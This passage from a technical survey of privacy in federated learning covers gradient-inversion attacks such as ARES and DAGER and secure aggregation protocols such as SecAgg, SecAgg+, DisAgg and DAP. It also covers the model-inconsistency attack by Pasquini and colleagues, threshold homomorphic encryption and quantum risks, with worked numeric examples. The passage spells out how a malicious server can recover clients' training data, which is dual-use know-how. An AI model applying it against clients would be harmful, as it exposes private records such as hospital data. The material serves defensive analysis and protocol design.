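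Several earlier attacks added a special layer to the network, which clients might notice. *ARES* keeps the agreed architecture and changes only its parameters. The attacker gives every neuron in one linear layer the same weights, so they all compute the same score for a given example, but different biases, which act as thresholds. Suppose one neuron responds to scores above 10 and the next to scores above 12. If only one example in the batch scores between 10 and 12, the difference between the two neurons' gradients comes from that example alone. Dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients then gives that example's input to the layer. This step works directly when the attacker has also set the next layer so that both neurons receive the same error signal.

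When the linear layer is not the first, the attacker must reconstruct the image from these values by looking for the simplest image that would produce them. Simple here means that it can be described with relatively few numbers, as in image compression. Gong and colleagues tested this on four-layer networks and measured quality by PSNR, which rises by 10 for every tenfold fall in the squared error. With 256 ImageNet photographs in a batch, ARES averaged 41.6, compared with 14.9 for an earlier malicious-server attack. They predicted that two linear layers of 1,024 neurons should be enough to recover over 80% of a batch of 384. In their other tests, the measured rates differed from predictions by only 3.5% on average.

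Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tested a malicious version of their attack, in which the server adjusts the biases so that a few neurons respond to one example, many to two and fewer to each larger number. The pattern comes from error-correcting codes, where it keeps a similar chain of subtractions going. From batches of 300 ImageNet photographs, the malicious server recovered 98%, while a server that only watched recovered 12%. When it had a sample of similar data to set the biases, the malicious server recovered every record in batches of 512 from a dataset of smartphone motion readings.

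Clients can in principle detect this kind of tampering. Valadi and colleagues cite research in which clients did so by inspecting the model or its gradients, and a layer whose neurons all have identical weights would look odd to anyone who checked. But a hospital would have to check each new model before training on it, and few phone owners could check at all.

### How far the attacks reach real systems

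Sceptics have argued that gradient inversion works mainly in laboratory conditions. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of the attacks, notes that servers that only watch the updates often succeed only when a client takes a single training step, and struggle with the many local steps of federated averaging. Many image networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales values by the average and spread of the current batch. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) criticises earlier attacks for assuming that these statistics stay fixed during training, which is uncommon in practice.

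That second obstacle has proved weaker than it looked. The 2022 paper itself reports reconstructions without the assumption, and Valadi and colleagues later showed that a server can often calculate the statistics exactly. A client typically returns a running average that is 90% the server's old value and 10% the client's own batch value. If the server sent 2.0 and receives 2.3, the batch value was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0.

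Even with this advantage, Valadi and colleagues mostly failed to reconstruct images. They gave their attacker a batch of one image and the correct label, and tested five modern networks trained on ImageNet. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture only from Swin-T, faint colours from two others, and little but noise from the remaining two. Small design choices mattered a great deal. For example, the attack worked on one version of ResNet18 but failed on another that differed only in the order of operations inside each block.

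A failed attack may only mean that the attacker searched badly, so they also tested whether the gradient pointed towards the true image. They moved in small steps from random noise towards that image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. If the gradient did point that way, the true step should have improved the match most. For YOLOv8-nano, a network that detects objects in pictures, at least one random step did better 97% of the time. The figures for two other detectors were 88% and 91%. This is good evidence that the gradient gives the usual search little guidance in these networks, although it does not rule out a different kind of attack.

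Five of the study's seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, but they tested a stronger attack than earlier studies had and stated clearly that they excluded malicious servers, text, and attackers who already have a model of what the client's images look like. An earlier attack called GradViT, which uses such prior knowledge, did reconstruct full-size images from a vision transformer. ViT-B/16, one of the two networks from which the study's attack recovered only noise, is also a vision transformer.

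Recent attacks have moved some of these limits much further than others, batch size most of all. A server that only watches can now recover over a hundred short texts from a client's update to a large language model, or over a hundred photographs from an update to a simple network, and a malicious server can recover several hundred. TIGER showed that slight noise and low-precision gradients no longer stop an attack on text.

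Local training steps still help protect the clients' data, but less than the survey suggested. *DAGER* recovered 95% of tokens from GPT-2 after a client had taken 40 steps, making ten passes over 16 texts in batches of four. Gong and colleagues also attacked clients that trained for several passes, but only with batches of eight. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi assumed a single step and left federated averaging to future work.

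The case for doubting that reconstruction works is still strongest for realistic image networks. The new results on images come from networks with two or four layers, and none of them overturns what Valadi and colleagues found for a passive server. The case is weaker for language models, because the attacks on LLaMA-2 and Gemma target the kind of model that organisations actually fine-tune. AEPD and EDPS's view that reconstruction will usually fail is reasonable for a large image classifier, but it was already too optimistic for text when they published it, a year after DAGER.

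All of these attacks start from one client's update. Keeping data on the clients also leaves the system open to attacks that don't require reading updates, such as a client poisoning the model or an attacker extracting training data from the finished model.

| Threat | Does keeping data on the clients help by itself? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a central data store | Yes | There is no pool of raw records to steal, although each client can still lose its own |
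| Honest-but-curious server | Partly | The server must reconstruct records from updates, which works well for some language models and simple networks but poorly for many large image models |
| Malicious server | Very little | The server can choose weights that expose hundreds of examples in one update, unless clients check the model |
| Malicious client | No | The client can send any update it likes, and nobody else can inspect the data behind it |
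| Theft of the finished model | No | A model can retain details of its training data wherever the training took place |

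## Secure aggregation, which lets the server read only the sum

Secure aggregation lets the server read the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates, which gradient inversion requires. In effect, other clients hold a second key to each update, so the server cannot read an update without their help.

The best-known protocol, usually called SecAgg, comes from a team at Google and Cornell Tech. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the protocol, which is designed for phones that can drop offline without warning and cannot contact one another directly. The server relays every message between them, so the clients have to agree on secrets through the same server they are hiding them from.

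### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a pairwise mask. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its input, and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose three clients hold the inputs 5, 7 and 9 and work modulo 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 20, clients 1 and 3 share 33, and clients 2 and 3 share 48.

| Client | Input | Pairwise masks | Upload (modulo 100) |
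|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 20 + 33 | 58 |
| 2 | 7 | − 20 + 48 | 35 |
| 3 | 9 | − 33 − 48 | 28 |

The uploads add up to 121, or 21 modulo 100, which is the sum of the inputs. The server learns nothing about client 1's input from the upload of 58 alone, because client 1's masks could add up to any number from 0 to 99. If client 2 gives the server its own input and both of its masks, the server learns that the other two inputs add up to 14, but it still cannot separate them without the remaining mask, 33.

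A real update contains a number for every weight in the model, and each number needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging a million random numbers for a million-weight model, two clients agree on a short seed. Each client expands the seed with a pseudorandom generator, a program that always turns the same seed into the same long list of random-looking numbers.

The clients get their seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which works even though the server reads every message. Both clients use the same public numbers, say a base of 5 and a modulus of 23. Client 1 picks the private key 6 and publishes 5⁶ = 8 (modulo 23). Client 2 picks 15 and publishes 5¹⁵ = 19. Client 1 then computes 19⁶ and client 2 computes 8¹⁵, and both get 2. The server sees only the 8 and the 19. With numbers of realistic size, an ordinary computer cannot practically compute the shared result from them. The secrecy of the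 masks therefore depends on the attacker having limited computing power, while the secrecy of Shamir's shares does not.

Federated averaging needs a weighted average, which the server can calculate from two sums. In the hospital example, each hospital multiplies its new weight by its record count and submits both the product and the count. The products 120, 270 and 660 add up to 1,050, and dividing by the total of 1,000 records gives 1.05, as before.

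The masks work on whole numbers, so clients round their values first. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) built a system for hospitals that hold recordings of brain activity. Their clients convert each value to a whole number no greater than 2²² and calculate modulo 2³². The total would stay below the modulus even if all 70 clients in their largest test sent the maximum.

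### Dropouts and the private mask

Suppose client 3 loses its connection just before it uploads. The server adds 58 and 35 and gets 93 instead of 12. The extra 81 is the sum of two masks, 33 and 48, that client 3's upload would have cancelled.

To prepare for dropouts, each client splits its private Diffie–Hellman key into Shamir shares and gives one to every other client. When client 3 disappears, enough of the remaining clients send the server their shares of its key. The server rebuilds the key, recalculates the two masks and subtracts them from 93 to get 12.

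But client 3 may only have been slow. If its upload of 28 arrives after the server has rebuilt its key, the server can calculate 28 + 33 + 48 = 109, which reveals client 3's value, 9. A malicious server could do this to any client by falsely reporting that it dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each client add another mask, which it shares with nobody. If client 3's private mask is 60, it uploads 88. A server that has removed the pairwise masks is left with 69, which is useless without the 60. The full formula for the upload of client u is

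yᵤ = xᵤ + PRG(bᵤ) + Σ PRG(sᵤᵥ) for all v > u − Σ PRG(sᵥᵤ) for all v < u (modulo R)

Here xᵤ is the client's input, PRG is the pseudorandom generator, bᵤ is the seed of the private mask, and sᵤᵥ is the seed that clients u and v agreed on. R is the modulus, which was 100 in the example.

Clients split the private seed into shares as well. For any client, the others will help to reveal the pairwise key or the private seed, but never both. The protocol runs as follows:

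1. Each client creates two Diffie–Hellman key pairs, one for the masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients. The server passes the public keys around.
2. Each client picks a private seed and splits it, along with its private masking key, into shares with a threshold of t. It encrypts a share of each for every other client, and the server delivers them.
3. Each client masks its update and uploads it.
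4. The server announces which clients have uploaded. Each of them signs the list, and checks that at least t clients have signed the same one.
5. For every client on the list, the remaining clients send shares of the private seed. For every client that dropped out, they send shares of the masking key. The server rebuilds these secrets, removes the masks and reads the sum.

If fewer than t clients remain, the server cannot remove the masks and the round fails. Step 4 is necessary only if the server might be malicious.

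### A server that tells clients different stories

An honest-but-curious server can read a client's update only if t clients pool their shares with it. If 32 of 100 clients might do so, setting t to 33 keeps the masks secure and lets 67 clients drop out. That is a poor choice in practice, because the 33 remaining clients could include only one honest client, whose update the others could work out by subtracting their own updates from the sum.

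A malicious server can try to get both of a victim's secrets. It tells some clients that the victim dropped out, and collects shares of the masking key from them. It tells the rest that the victim survived, and collects shares of the private seed. Suppose that c of the n clients are corrupt, meaning that they cooperate with the server and hand over both kinds of share. The server then needs t − c honest clients for each secret. No honest client gives it both kinds, so it needs 2(t − c) of them in total, and only n − c exist. The attack is therefore impossible if

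2(t − c) > n − c, or equivalently 2t > n + c

With 100 clients of which 32 are corrupt, 2t must exceed 132, so the threshold t is 67 and at most 33 clients may drop out. The sum then contains at least 35 honest updates. The same threshold withstands a 33rd corrupt client but not a 34th, because the server would then need 66 honest clients for its attack, and there are exactly 66. Those 34 corrupt clients could also block the round without the server's help by refusing to take part.

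The signatures in step 4 prevent a subtler version of the attack. Without them, a server with 32 corrupt clients could give each of the 68 honest clients a different list of 33 supposed dropouts. It would collect 68 × 33 = 2,244 shares of masking keys from the honest clients. Each key requires only 35 of these, because the corrupt clients supply the other 32, so the server could rebuild up to 64 keys and leave only four honest clients' updates in the sum.

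These protections don't help a client if the server has faked all the other clients, because the server would then hold all of that client's shares. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require a trusted directory of the clients' signing keys. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, objects that verifying who holds a key does not make the holder trustworthy.

### What the protocol costs

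Bonawitz and colleagues wanted the protocol to send no more than twice as much data as plain uploads. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values each, it sends 1.73 times as much. The clients' work is modest too: under two seconds of computing in a round of 1,000 clients with 100,000 values each. The server's time depends heavily on dropouts, as their single-threaded prototype showed:

| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
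|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 seconds | 62 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 181 seconds | 414 seconds |

Each client that drops out leaves an uncancelled mask with every client that remains. If 50 of 500 clients drop out, the server must regenerate 50 × 450 = 22,500 pairwise masks, but only 450 private ones. These tests omitted the signatures, which Bonawitz and colleagues expected to add little. Liu and colleagues point out that attackers could drop out deliberately to slow the system down.

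Their own protocol avoids the problem with a special generator, for which adding two seeds adds the lists they produce. The remaining clients add up their shares of one another's seeds, just as the holders earlier added shares of 7 and 5 to get 12. The server rebuilds one combined seed and expands it once to get the combined mask. The server's running time falls as more clients drop out, because there is less to add.

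In LightSecAgg, So and colleagues also had the server reconstruct a single combined mask. They trained models 8.5 to 12.7 times faster than with SecAgg in tests with up to 200 clients, but assumed that the server and clients were honest-but-curious.

### Fewer key holders

In SecAgg, every client holds a share of every other client's secrets. In 2020 Bell and colleagues published SecAgg+, in which each client exchanges both masks and shares with only a random set of neighbours. With N clients, the number of neighbours grows as log N, so the server's work on masks grows as N log N instead of N². Judging by the speedups So and colleagues report over both protocols, SecAgg+ was about three times as fast as SecAgg in their tests.

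The links between neighbours must connect all the clients. If the clients formed two separate clusters, the masks would cancel within each one, and the server could read two subtotals.

Only a client's neighbours now hold the second key to its update. If each client has 40 neighbours and a threshold of 30, an honest-but-curious server needs help from 30 of them to read the update. A malicious server that gives neighbours conflicting information needs only 20, by the same calculation as before. If a tenth of a large population is corrupt, the chance that 20 or more of a client's 40 random neighbours are corrupt is about one in five billion.

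That figure assumes that the attacker cannot choose which phones to break into. An attacker who can choose, and who knows the victim's neighbours, needs to break into only those 20, even in a round of a million clients. Bonawitz and colleagues had already warned that a malicious server could use its knowledge of the neighbours to decide which clients to drop.

Rajabi and Toorani build on SecAgg+ and respond to these risks by letting each client choose the neighbours that hold its shares. The server must also commit to one list of public keys, which clients can check. Neighbours release their shares only after collecting enough signed acknowledgements that they agree on who took part. In simulations with 10, 40 and 70 hospitals, these safeguards added computation, messages and time to each round. The safeguards also depend on an honest setup phase in which clients register their keys.

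Other protocols appoint a committee that holds keys for everybody. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier ones. Flamingo (2023) reuses its setup over many rounds and has a small group of "decryptors" that helps the server remove the masks. Willow, which Bell-Clark and colleagues first released in 2024, has a fixed committee for decryption and separate verifiers that audit the server.

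In DisAgg, Mehmood and colleagues' own protocol, the server picks some of the round's clients as aggregators, and every other client splits its whole update into shares for them instead of masking it. Each aggregator adds up the shares it receives and sends the server one combined share. The server reconstructs the sum of the updates from these combined shares.

To save bandwidth, DisAgg packs many values into each share, which creates two thresholds. A group of up to t_c aggregators learns nothing about an update, while t_r of them can recover all of it. A group between the two sizes may learn part of it. Packing more values into each share widens the gap between t_c and t_r. Mehmood and colleagues choose the number of aggregators so that, if a tenth of all clients collude, the chance that t_c or more of the aggregators are colluders is below one in a trillion.

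| Protocol | Who holds the second key | Whom an attacker must corrupt besides the server |
|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | All the other clients in the round | t of n clients, or 2t − n if the server is malicious (67 or 34 out of 100 in the example) |
| SecAgg+ | The client's own k neighbours | t of those neighbours, or 2t − k if the server is malicious (30 or 20 out of 40 in the example) |
| Flamingo | A small committee of decryptors | Enough members that the corrupt and absent ones together make up a third of the committee |
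| Willow | A fixed committee | As many members as the decryption threshold |
| DisAgg | A committee drawn from each round's clients | More than t_c aggregators to learn anything, and t_r to learn everything |

Mehmood and colleagues simulated a round with 100,000 clients and 100,000 values per client. DisAgg took 65 seconds with 830 aggregators, while OPA, which they describe as the fastest earlier protocol, took 298 seconds. They measured the computing time and estimated the communication time from typical 5G speeds.

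The drawback is how much data the aggregators must download. For a million clients and a million values, each aggregator would download more than 12 gigabytes per round in the fastest configuration. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that a larger committee could reduce this to 269 megabytes and still be three times as fast as OPA, though that is a lot for a phone to download.

Committees also leave an attacker fewer parties to corrupt. In SecAgg, the number of clients an attacker must corrupt grows with the size of the round, but a committee can stay small as the round grows. DisAgg redraws its committee often, which makes it hard to corrupt the right phones in advance. Willow's fixed committee gives an attacker more time to collect keys, just as unchanged Shamir shares do. However, DisAgg assumes an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server could appoint its own accomplices as aggregators,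 and Mehmood and colleagues say that protecting against this would require a trusted public source of randomness to choose the aggregators.

### Groups too small to hide in

Even a perfect protocol reveals the sum, and in a small group that can be enough to work out one member's contribution. The first two hospitals in the earlier example know that they contributed 0.12 and 0.27 to the new weight of 1.05. If they tell each other these numbers, they can subtract both from the total and find, without the server's help or any shares, that the third contributed 0.66. Since the third holds 60% of the records, its own weight must be 1.10.

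In a small group, it is also harder to find a threshold that is secure and still tolerates dropouts. An illustration of SecAgg by So and colleagues has three clients, of which one is curious and one may drop out, and a threshold of 2. This threshold is safe if the server is honest but curious. Against a malicious server and one corrupt client, the threshold must be 3, so no client can drop out.

The server can also try to recover training examples from the sum itself. If every client takes a single training step, the sum of their gradients looks like the gradient of one client that trained on all their examples. Ten clients with eight examples each are equivalent to one client with a batch of 80, and the best attacks on simple networks and language models can recover examples from a batch of that size. The server would not know whose examples it had recovered, although the contents of a medical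 record, for example, might make that obvious.

A malicious server can recover individual updates by repeating a round. For example, it could send three hospitals the same model three times, each time claiming that a different hospital has dropped out. If their updates are 5, 7 and 9, the server gets the sums 12, 14 and 16. Each update is in two of these sums, so they add up to 42, twice the total of 21. Subtracting each sum from 21 gives 9, 7 and 5.

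In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) describe a more general version by Lam and colleagues but consider it impractical for phones, which probably take part only once. It also requires clients to train on the same data every time. Hospitals fit those conditions much better. A hospital could protect itself by refusing to train twice on the same model, or by training on a new random batch each time so that its answer changes.

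### Different models for different clients

Pasquini and colleagues found a way for the server to isolate one client's update in a group of any size, without corrupting anyone else or breaking the protocol. The server chooses the model each client trains, so it can influence the update each client sends. It sends the victim the real model and every other client a model that cannot learn.

The server can easily make such a model from a network with ReLU neurons by setting their weights to zero and their biases to zero or below, which keeps every output at zero. Clients that honestly train this model send gradients of zero. In the three-client example, clients 1 and 2 would submit 0 instead of 5 and 7, so the sum would be 9, client 3's value. If clients send new weights rather than gradients, clients 1 and 2 return the dead model unchanged, and the server subtracts its known weights from the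 total.

The masks still cancel correctly, so a higher threshold does not help. Adding clients does not help either, since a victim is as exposed among a million clients as among three. The server can read only one client's update in full per round this way, but it can alternate these attacks with normal training.

Clients could easily notice a gradient that is zero everywhere, so Pasquini and colleagues also designed a stealthier attack. It tests whether the victim's batch contains a particular record, such as a photograph the server already has. The server trains two of the model's parameters to produce a gradient only when that record is present, and disables the same two parameters in everyone else's copy. The rest of the sum looks normal. On a small image network, the test was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images. It never missed the target, but similar images sometimes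 caused false positives.

Pasquini and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation had given users a "false sense of security". Their criticism is fair if the server is malicious and nobody checks the models, but the protocol still protects against an honest-but-curious server.

The countermeasure with the least overhead is for a client to drop out whenever its gradient is zero everywhere. Only the victim would then remain, and the server would have too few shares to unmask the victim's update, so the round would fail. However, this does not catch the two-parameter attack, because ordinary training also leaves many individual gradients at zero.

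A better defence is to check that all clients have the same model, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that clients exchange their models or short digital fingerprints of them. The clients have to sign these fingerprints because the server relays the messages and could replace them. A client could go ahead once t signatures match its own model, and the condition 2t > n + c would ensure that two different models could not both collect enough signatures. With 1,000 clients and 64-byte signatures, each client would download about 64 kilobytes. This is much less than the 1.15 megabytes that each client exchanged in Bonawitz and colleagues' test of that size, but phones could drop out during the extra step.

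Clients could avoid the extra messages by mixing the model's fingerprint into the seeds of their pairwise masks. Two clients with different models would then generate masks that do not cancel, so the server would get random numbers instead of the victim's update. Rajabi and Toorani's safeguards would not have this effect, because they bind the server to one set of keys and participants but not to one model.

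The server can still send everyone the same malicious model, as Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge. It could choose weights that expose individual examples in the sum, as *ARES* did with single updates. Group size matters here because a sum over a thousand phones with eight examples each covers 8,000 examples, far more than the several hundred that such attacks have handled, whereas a sum over ten hospitals with the same batch size covers only 80.

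## Dividing decryption among separate servers and key holders

Secure aggregation relies on phones to hold keys for one another, but phones often drop out. A designer can instead divide control among organisations by splitting each update into shares and sending one to each of two or three separately run servers. Clients can also encrypt their updates under a key that is split among several holders, who have to cooperate to decrypt anything. This suits hospitals, which can hold the pieces themselves.

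### Two servers that see only random numbers

With two servers, each client splits its update into two additive shares and sends one to each server. Suppose three clients hold 5, 7 and 9 and work modulo 100.

| Client | Input | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 62 | 43 |
| 2 | 7 | 18 | 89 |
| 3 | 9 | 71 | 38 |
| Total (modulo 100) | 21 | 51 | 70 |

Each server adds up its own column. The two totals, 51 and 70, sum to 121, which is 21 modulo 100. Server A learns nothing about client 1 from the 62 unless server B reveals the 43.

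Clients don't need keys from one another, and each can go offline after a single upload. If a client drops out before uploading, there are no masks to remove. Sending two full shares would double the upload, but a pseudorandom generator can produce one of them from a 32-byte seed, so the client can send one server the seed instead of the share.

Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh at Stanford introduced this architecture in 2017 with a system called Prio. Prio's clients also attach a proof that each hidden value is within the permitted range.

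The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is standardizing this approach. Draft 20 of *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (DAP; Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) appeared in October 2026. The working group has reached consensus but still has revisions to make. A companion draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), specifies the cryptography that DAP relies on.

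DAP uses two servers, the Leader and the Helper. A client encrypts one share of its data for each server and sends both shares to the Leader, which passes on the Helper's share but cannot read it. The servers add up their shares and send the encrypted totals to a Collector, the party that wants the result. An attacker who controls one server, the Collector and some of the clients learns only the total for the honest clients.

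That protection prevents a single server from reading an update, but not from changing the result. If server B reports 75 instead of 70, the Collector gets 26 instead of 21 and cannot detect the error. Geoghegan and colleagues state that either server can change the result by any amount or block it by refusing to respond.

The servers also have to refuse some requests. If they released a total for three clients and then a new total after a fourth joined, anyone could subtract the first from the second to find the fourth client's value. DAP therefore lets the Collector collect each batch only once, and only if it contains a minimum number of reports. Each encrypted share is tied to the task's settings, so a malicious Leader cannot trick the Helper into accepting a lower minimum. In one mode, however, the Leader chooses the reports in each batch and could fill one with reports from a single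 client. To prevent this, clients would have to prove their identity in a way the Helper can also check.

Adding a second server does not stop the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, in which the victim trains the real model and everyone else trains a model that cannot learn. The shares add up correctly whichever model each client trained. If the party that hands out the models also receives the total, it can read the victim's update without help from either server. To prevent this, the servers would have to check that every client received the same model.

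### A deployment with five organisations

In 2020 and 2021, Apple and Google built a two-server system to measure how well their COVID-19 exposure alerts were working. Public health authorities wanted to know, for example, how many alerts phones had displayed, but not which phones. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how five organisations divided the work in the United States:

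| Organisation | Job | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google | Each received uploads from its own phones, checked that the phones were genuine and removed network addresses and exact upload times | Who sent a report, but only in encrypted form |
| Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt | Added up one set of shares | Random-looking numbers without names |
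| National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health | Added up the other set | Random-looking numbers without names |
| MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation | Combined the two totals for the health authorities | The totals |

MITRE also compared the lists of reports that the two aggregators had counted, and discarded the batch if the lists differed. Both users and their health authority had to opt in.

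The mathematics did not prevent ISRG and the National Cancer Institute from pooling their shares, so the system relied on the two organisations being separate and not colluding. Geoghegan (2022), an ISRG engineer, reports in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* that the two aggregators ran on different clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that no cloud company held both sets of shares. This made the system harder to run. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could fetch a file from Google's, and a mistake at any step could leave a security hole.

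Some single points of compromise remained. ISRG developed the aggregation software and had to make it work on both clouds, which suggests that both aggregators ran the same code and shared its flaws. Phones also accepted the aggregators' encryption keys because a certificate authority controlled by Apple had certified them. An attacker who took over that authority could have certified two false keys and then read both shares of any upload they intercepted. Apple and Google's statement that not even they could see an individual contribution was therefore true only if they used that authority honestly and shipped the phone software they had described. Geoghegan explains that clients in the newer protocol fetch keys directly from each aggregator.

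Most US states shut down their exposure notification systems when the public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023, according to Powers's *Successful COVID-19 Exposure Notification System Shuts Down in Most States*. Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications* dates Apple and Google's final shutdown to 18 September 2023.

ISRG used what it had learned to build Divvi Up, a general service that runs a DAP aggregator for other organisations. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) announced that Firefox would use it. ISRG (2025) reported that Divvi Up was in production and that its engineers were working with the IETF on an extension for machine learning. These deployments show that independent organisations can run split servers for years. They only count things like clicks and delays, however, so they don't show that the method works for model updates containing millions of numbers.

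### Three servers that can catch a cheat

*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) presents Clover, a three-server system that sums model updates and can detect a server that tampers with the sum. To reduce the upload, each client sends only the largest numbers in its update, perhaps 1% of the total.

This creates a privacy problem because the positions of the largest numbers can reveal something about the training data. Standard secure aggregation cannot easily hide these positions, since it adds numbers position by position and each client picks different positions. In Clover, the client encodes the positions as a rearrangement of the list. The servers apply the rearrangement to shares of the numbers, so each number ends up in the right place without any server learning the number or its place.

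Clover detects tampering with message authentication codes, which are check values computed with a secret key. If the key is 3 and the true total is 21, the check value is their product, 63. A server that adds 5 to the total would also have to add 15 to the check value, but it does not know the key. Real keys are far too large to guess. Each server also adds noise to the model for differential privacy, and a statistical test checks that the noise has roughly the right distribution.

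Xu and colleagues found that these checks multiplied the traffic between servers by about 2.67 and the servers' running time by up to 3.67, but hardly affected the clients. That is a moderate overhead for closing the gap in DAP. Their guarantee holds only if at least two of the three servers are honest.

### One key in several pieces

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In its ordinary form, whoever holds the decryption key can decrypt each client's update as well as the sum. Threshold homomorphic encryption divides the key among n holders so that any t of them can decrypt together without assembling the key.

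Largillier, Paygambar and colleagues (2026) built such a system for hospitals and research centres, described in *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics*. The clients themselves hold the key. The simplified version below has three clients, a threshold of two, and arithmetic modulo 101.

1. **Joint key generation.** The clients pick secret pieces of 1, 2 and 3. Each multiplies its piece by a public number, 20, and publishes the negative of the result: 81, 61 and 41. These add up to the public key, 82. The matching secret key is 6, the sum of the pieces, which no client knows.
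2. **Sharing the pieces.** Each client splits its piece with Shamir's scheme and gives every client a share. Each client then adds up the shares it holds. If the three lines are 1 + 4x, 2 + x and 3 + 5x, the sums are 16, 26 and 36, and any two of them determine the secret key.
3. **Encryption.** To encrypt a value m, a client picks a random number r and uploads the pair (82r + m, 20r). Clients with the values 5, 7 and 9 and the random numbers 3, 2 and 5 upload (49, 60), (70, 40) and (15, 100).
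4. **Encrypted addition.** The server adds up the pairs and gets (33, 99).
5. **Partial decryption.** Clients 1 and 2 multiply 99 by their shares of the key, 16 and 26, and get 69 and 49.
6. **Combination.** These results fall by 20 from client 1 to client 2, so one step back from 69 is 89. Adding 33 gives 122, which is 21 modulo 101, the sum of the values.

The calculation works because 89 is 99 × 6, the value needed to cancel the random part of the encrypted sum. Clients 1 and 3 would also get 89.

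The example is insecure because anyone could calculate the secret key from 20 and 82. The real scheme replaces the numbers with polynomials of 16,384 coefficients and adds small random errors. To recover the key, an attacker would then have to solve the ring learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. Clients scale up their values before encrypting them, so the errors barely affect the result.

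In MOSAIC-FL, the server sends the encrypted average back to the clients, which exchange partial decryptions to recover the new model. The server cannot read the updates or the model, whereas in SecAgg it can read the sum of the updates.

Largillier and colleagues tested the system with four clients and a threshold of three. Encryption lengthened a round from 10.6 to 17.3 seconds for a small image network, but only from 159 to 167 seconds for a larger model that classifies breast cancers from gene activity. Encryption did not reduce accuracy. With 16 clients and a threshold of nine, communication took 14.2 seconds per round, compared with less than 0.1 seconds without encryption. All the clients ran on one powerful computer, so hospitals connected over the internet would probably wait longer.

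Encrypted updates are also much bigger. With these settings, a value that normally takes 4 bytes could take up to 219, so an update to the cancer model, which has 679,000 values, could grow from under 3 megabytes to almost 150.

### Partial decryptions that give away the key

A partial decryption can expose the holder's share. In the example, anyone who knows the 99 and sees client 1's 69 can divide 69 by 99, modulo 101, to get client 1's share, 16. In real systems, holders therefore add fresh random noise to each partial decryption, small enough not to spoil the result.

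Largillier and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, warn that this noise does not always protect schemes like their own, in which the holders know which group is decrypting. An attacker can collect partial decryptions from different groups and combine them so that the noise cancels. The attacker can then recover the holders' shares of the key using the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders.

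To prevent this, MOSAIC-FL creates new keys in every round. An attacker may see different groups decrypt in different rounds, but their results involve different keys. This appears to work only if one group does all the decrypting within a round. If a key holder dropped out partway through and a different group took over, the attacker would again have results from two groups for the same key.

The remedy also means that clients can no longer use one public key for any number of rounds, which was one of the scheme's attractions. Largillier and colleagues consider the extra work negligible compared with training. The remedy does affect availability, because although any t clients can decrypt, every client contributes a piece when the group creates a key. A hospital that is offline at that moment delays the others unless they go ahead without it.

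Fresh keys do not help if the server lies about what it sends for decryption. It could send out one hospital's encrypted update and label it as the average. The clients would decrypt it for one another, and a single client working with the server could pass on the result. MOSAIC-FL rules this out by assuming that the server follows the protocol and that participants do not collude. Its key holders can refuse to decrypt, but they cannot check whether a ciphertext contains the average or one hospital's update.

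### Keys that open only the sum

Functional encryption addresses that weakness with keys that reveal only the result of a particular calculation on the encrypted data, such as a weighted sum. Wang, Han and Meng (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption*, split such a key among several aggregators, any t of which can together decrypt the sum. Each encrypted update carries a label for its round, so an aggregator cannot combine one client's old update with the other clients' new ones.

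Their system, VTSAFL, also detects false partial decryptions. Each aggregator must prove that it used its real share of the key, without revealing the share, by showing that the same secret exponent x produced two public numbers, gˣ and hˣ. Clients discard any partial decryption that fails the check and combine the rest.

Wang and colleagues report that, in tests on handwritten digits, VTSAFL cut training time by more than 40% and communication by up to half compared with an existing scheme. However, functional encryption usually depends on a trusted authority that creates a master key and derives the other keys from it. Whoever holds the master key could make a key that decrypts a single client's update, so requiring a threshold of aggregators does not protect clients from that party.

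### What a quantum computer could open

MOSAIC-FL's security depends on a structured-lattice problem being hard to solve, which cryptographers hope will be true even for quantum computers. The US encryption and signature standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems of the same type, but MOSAIC-FL uses different settings, so trust in the standards does not automatically extend to it.

The alternatives are vulnerable to large quantum computers. VTSAFL relies on a relative of the Diffie–Hellman problem, which such a computer could solve with Shor's 1994 algorithm. Additive shares don't depend on that problem being hard, but a client has to encrypt them before sending them, and DAP's default encryption method also uses a form of Diffie–Hellman. The Leader handles both encrypted shares, so it could store the Helper's and decrypt it years later if it gained access to a large quantum computer.

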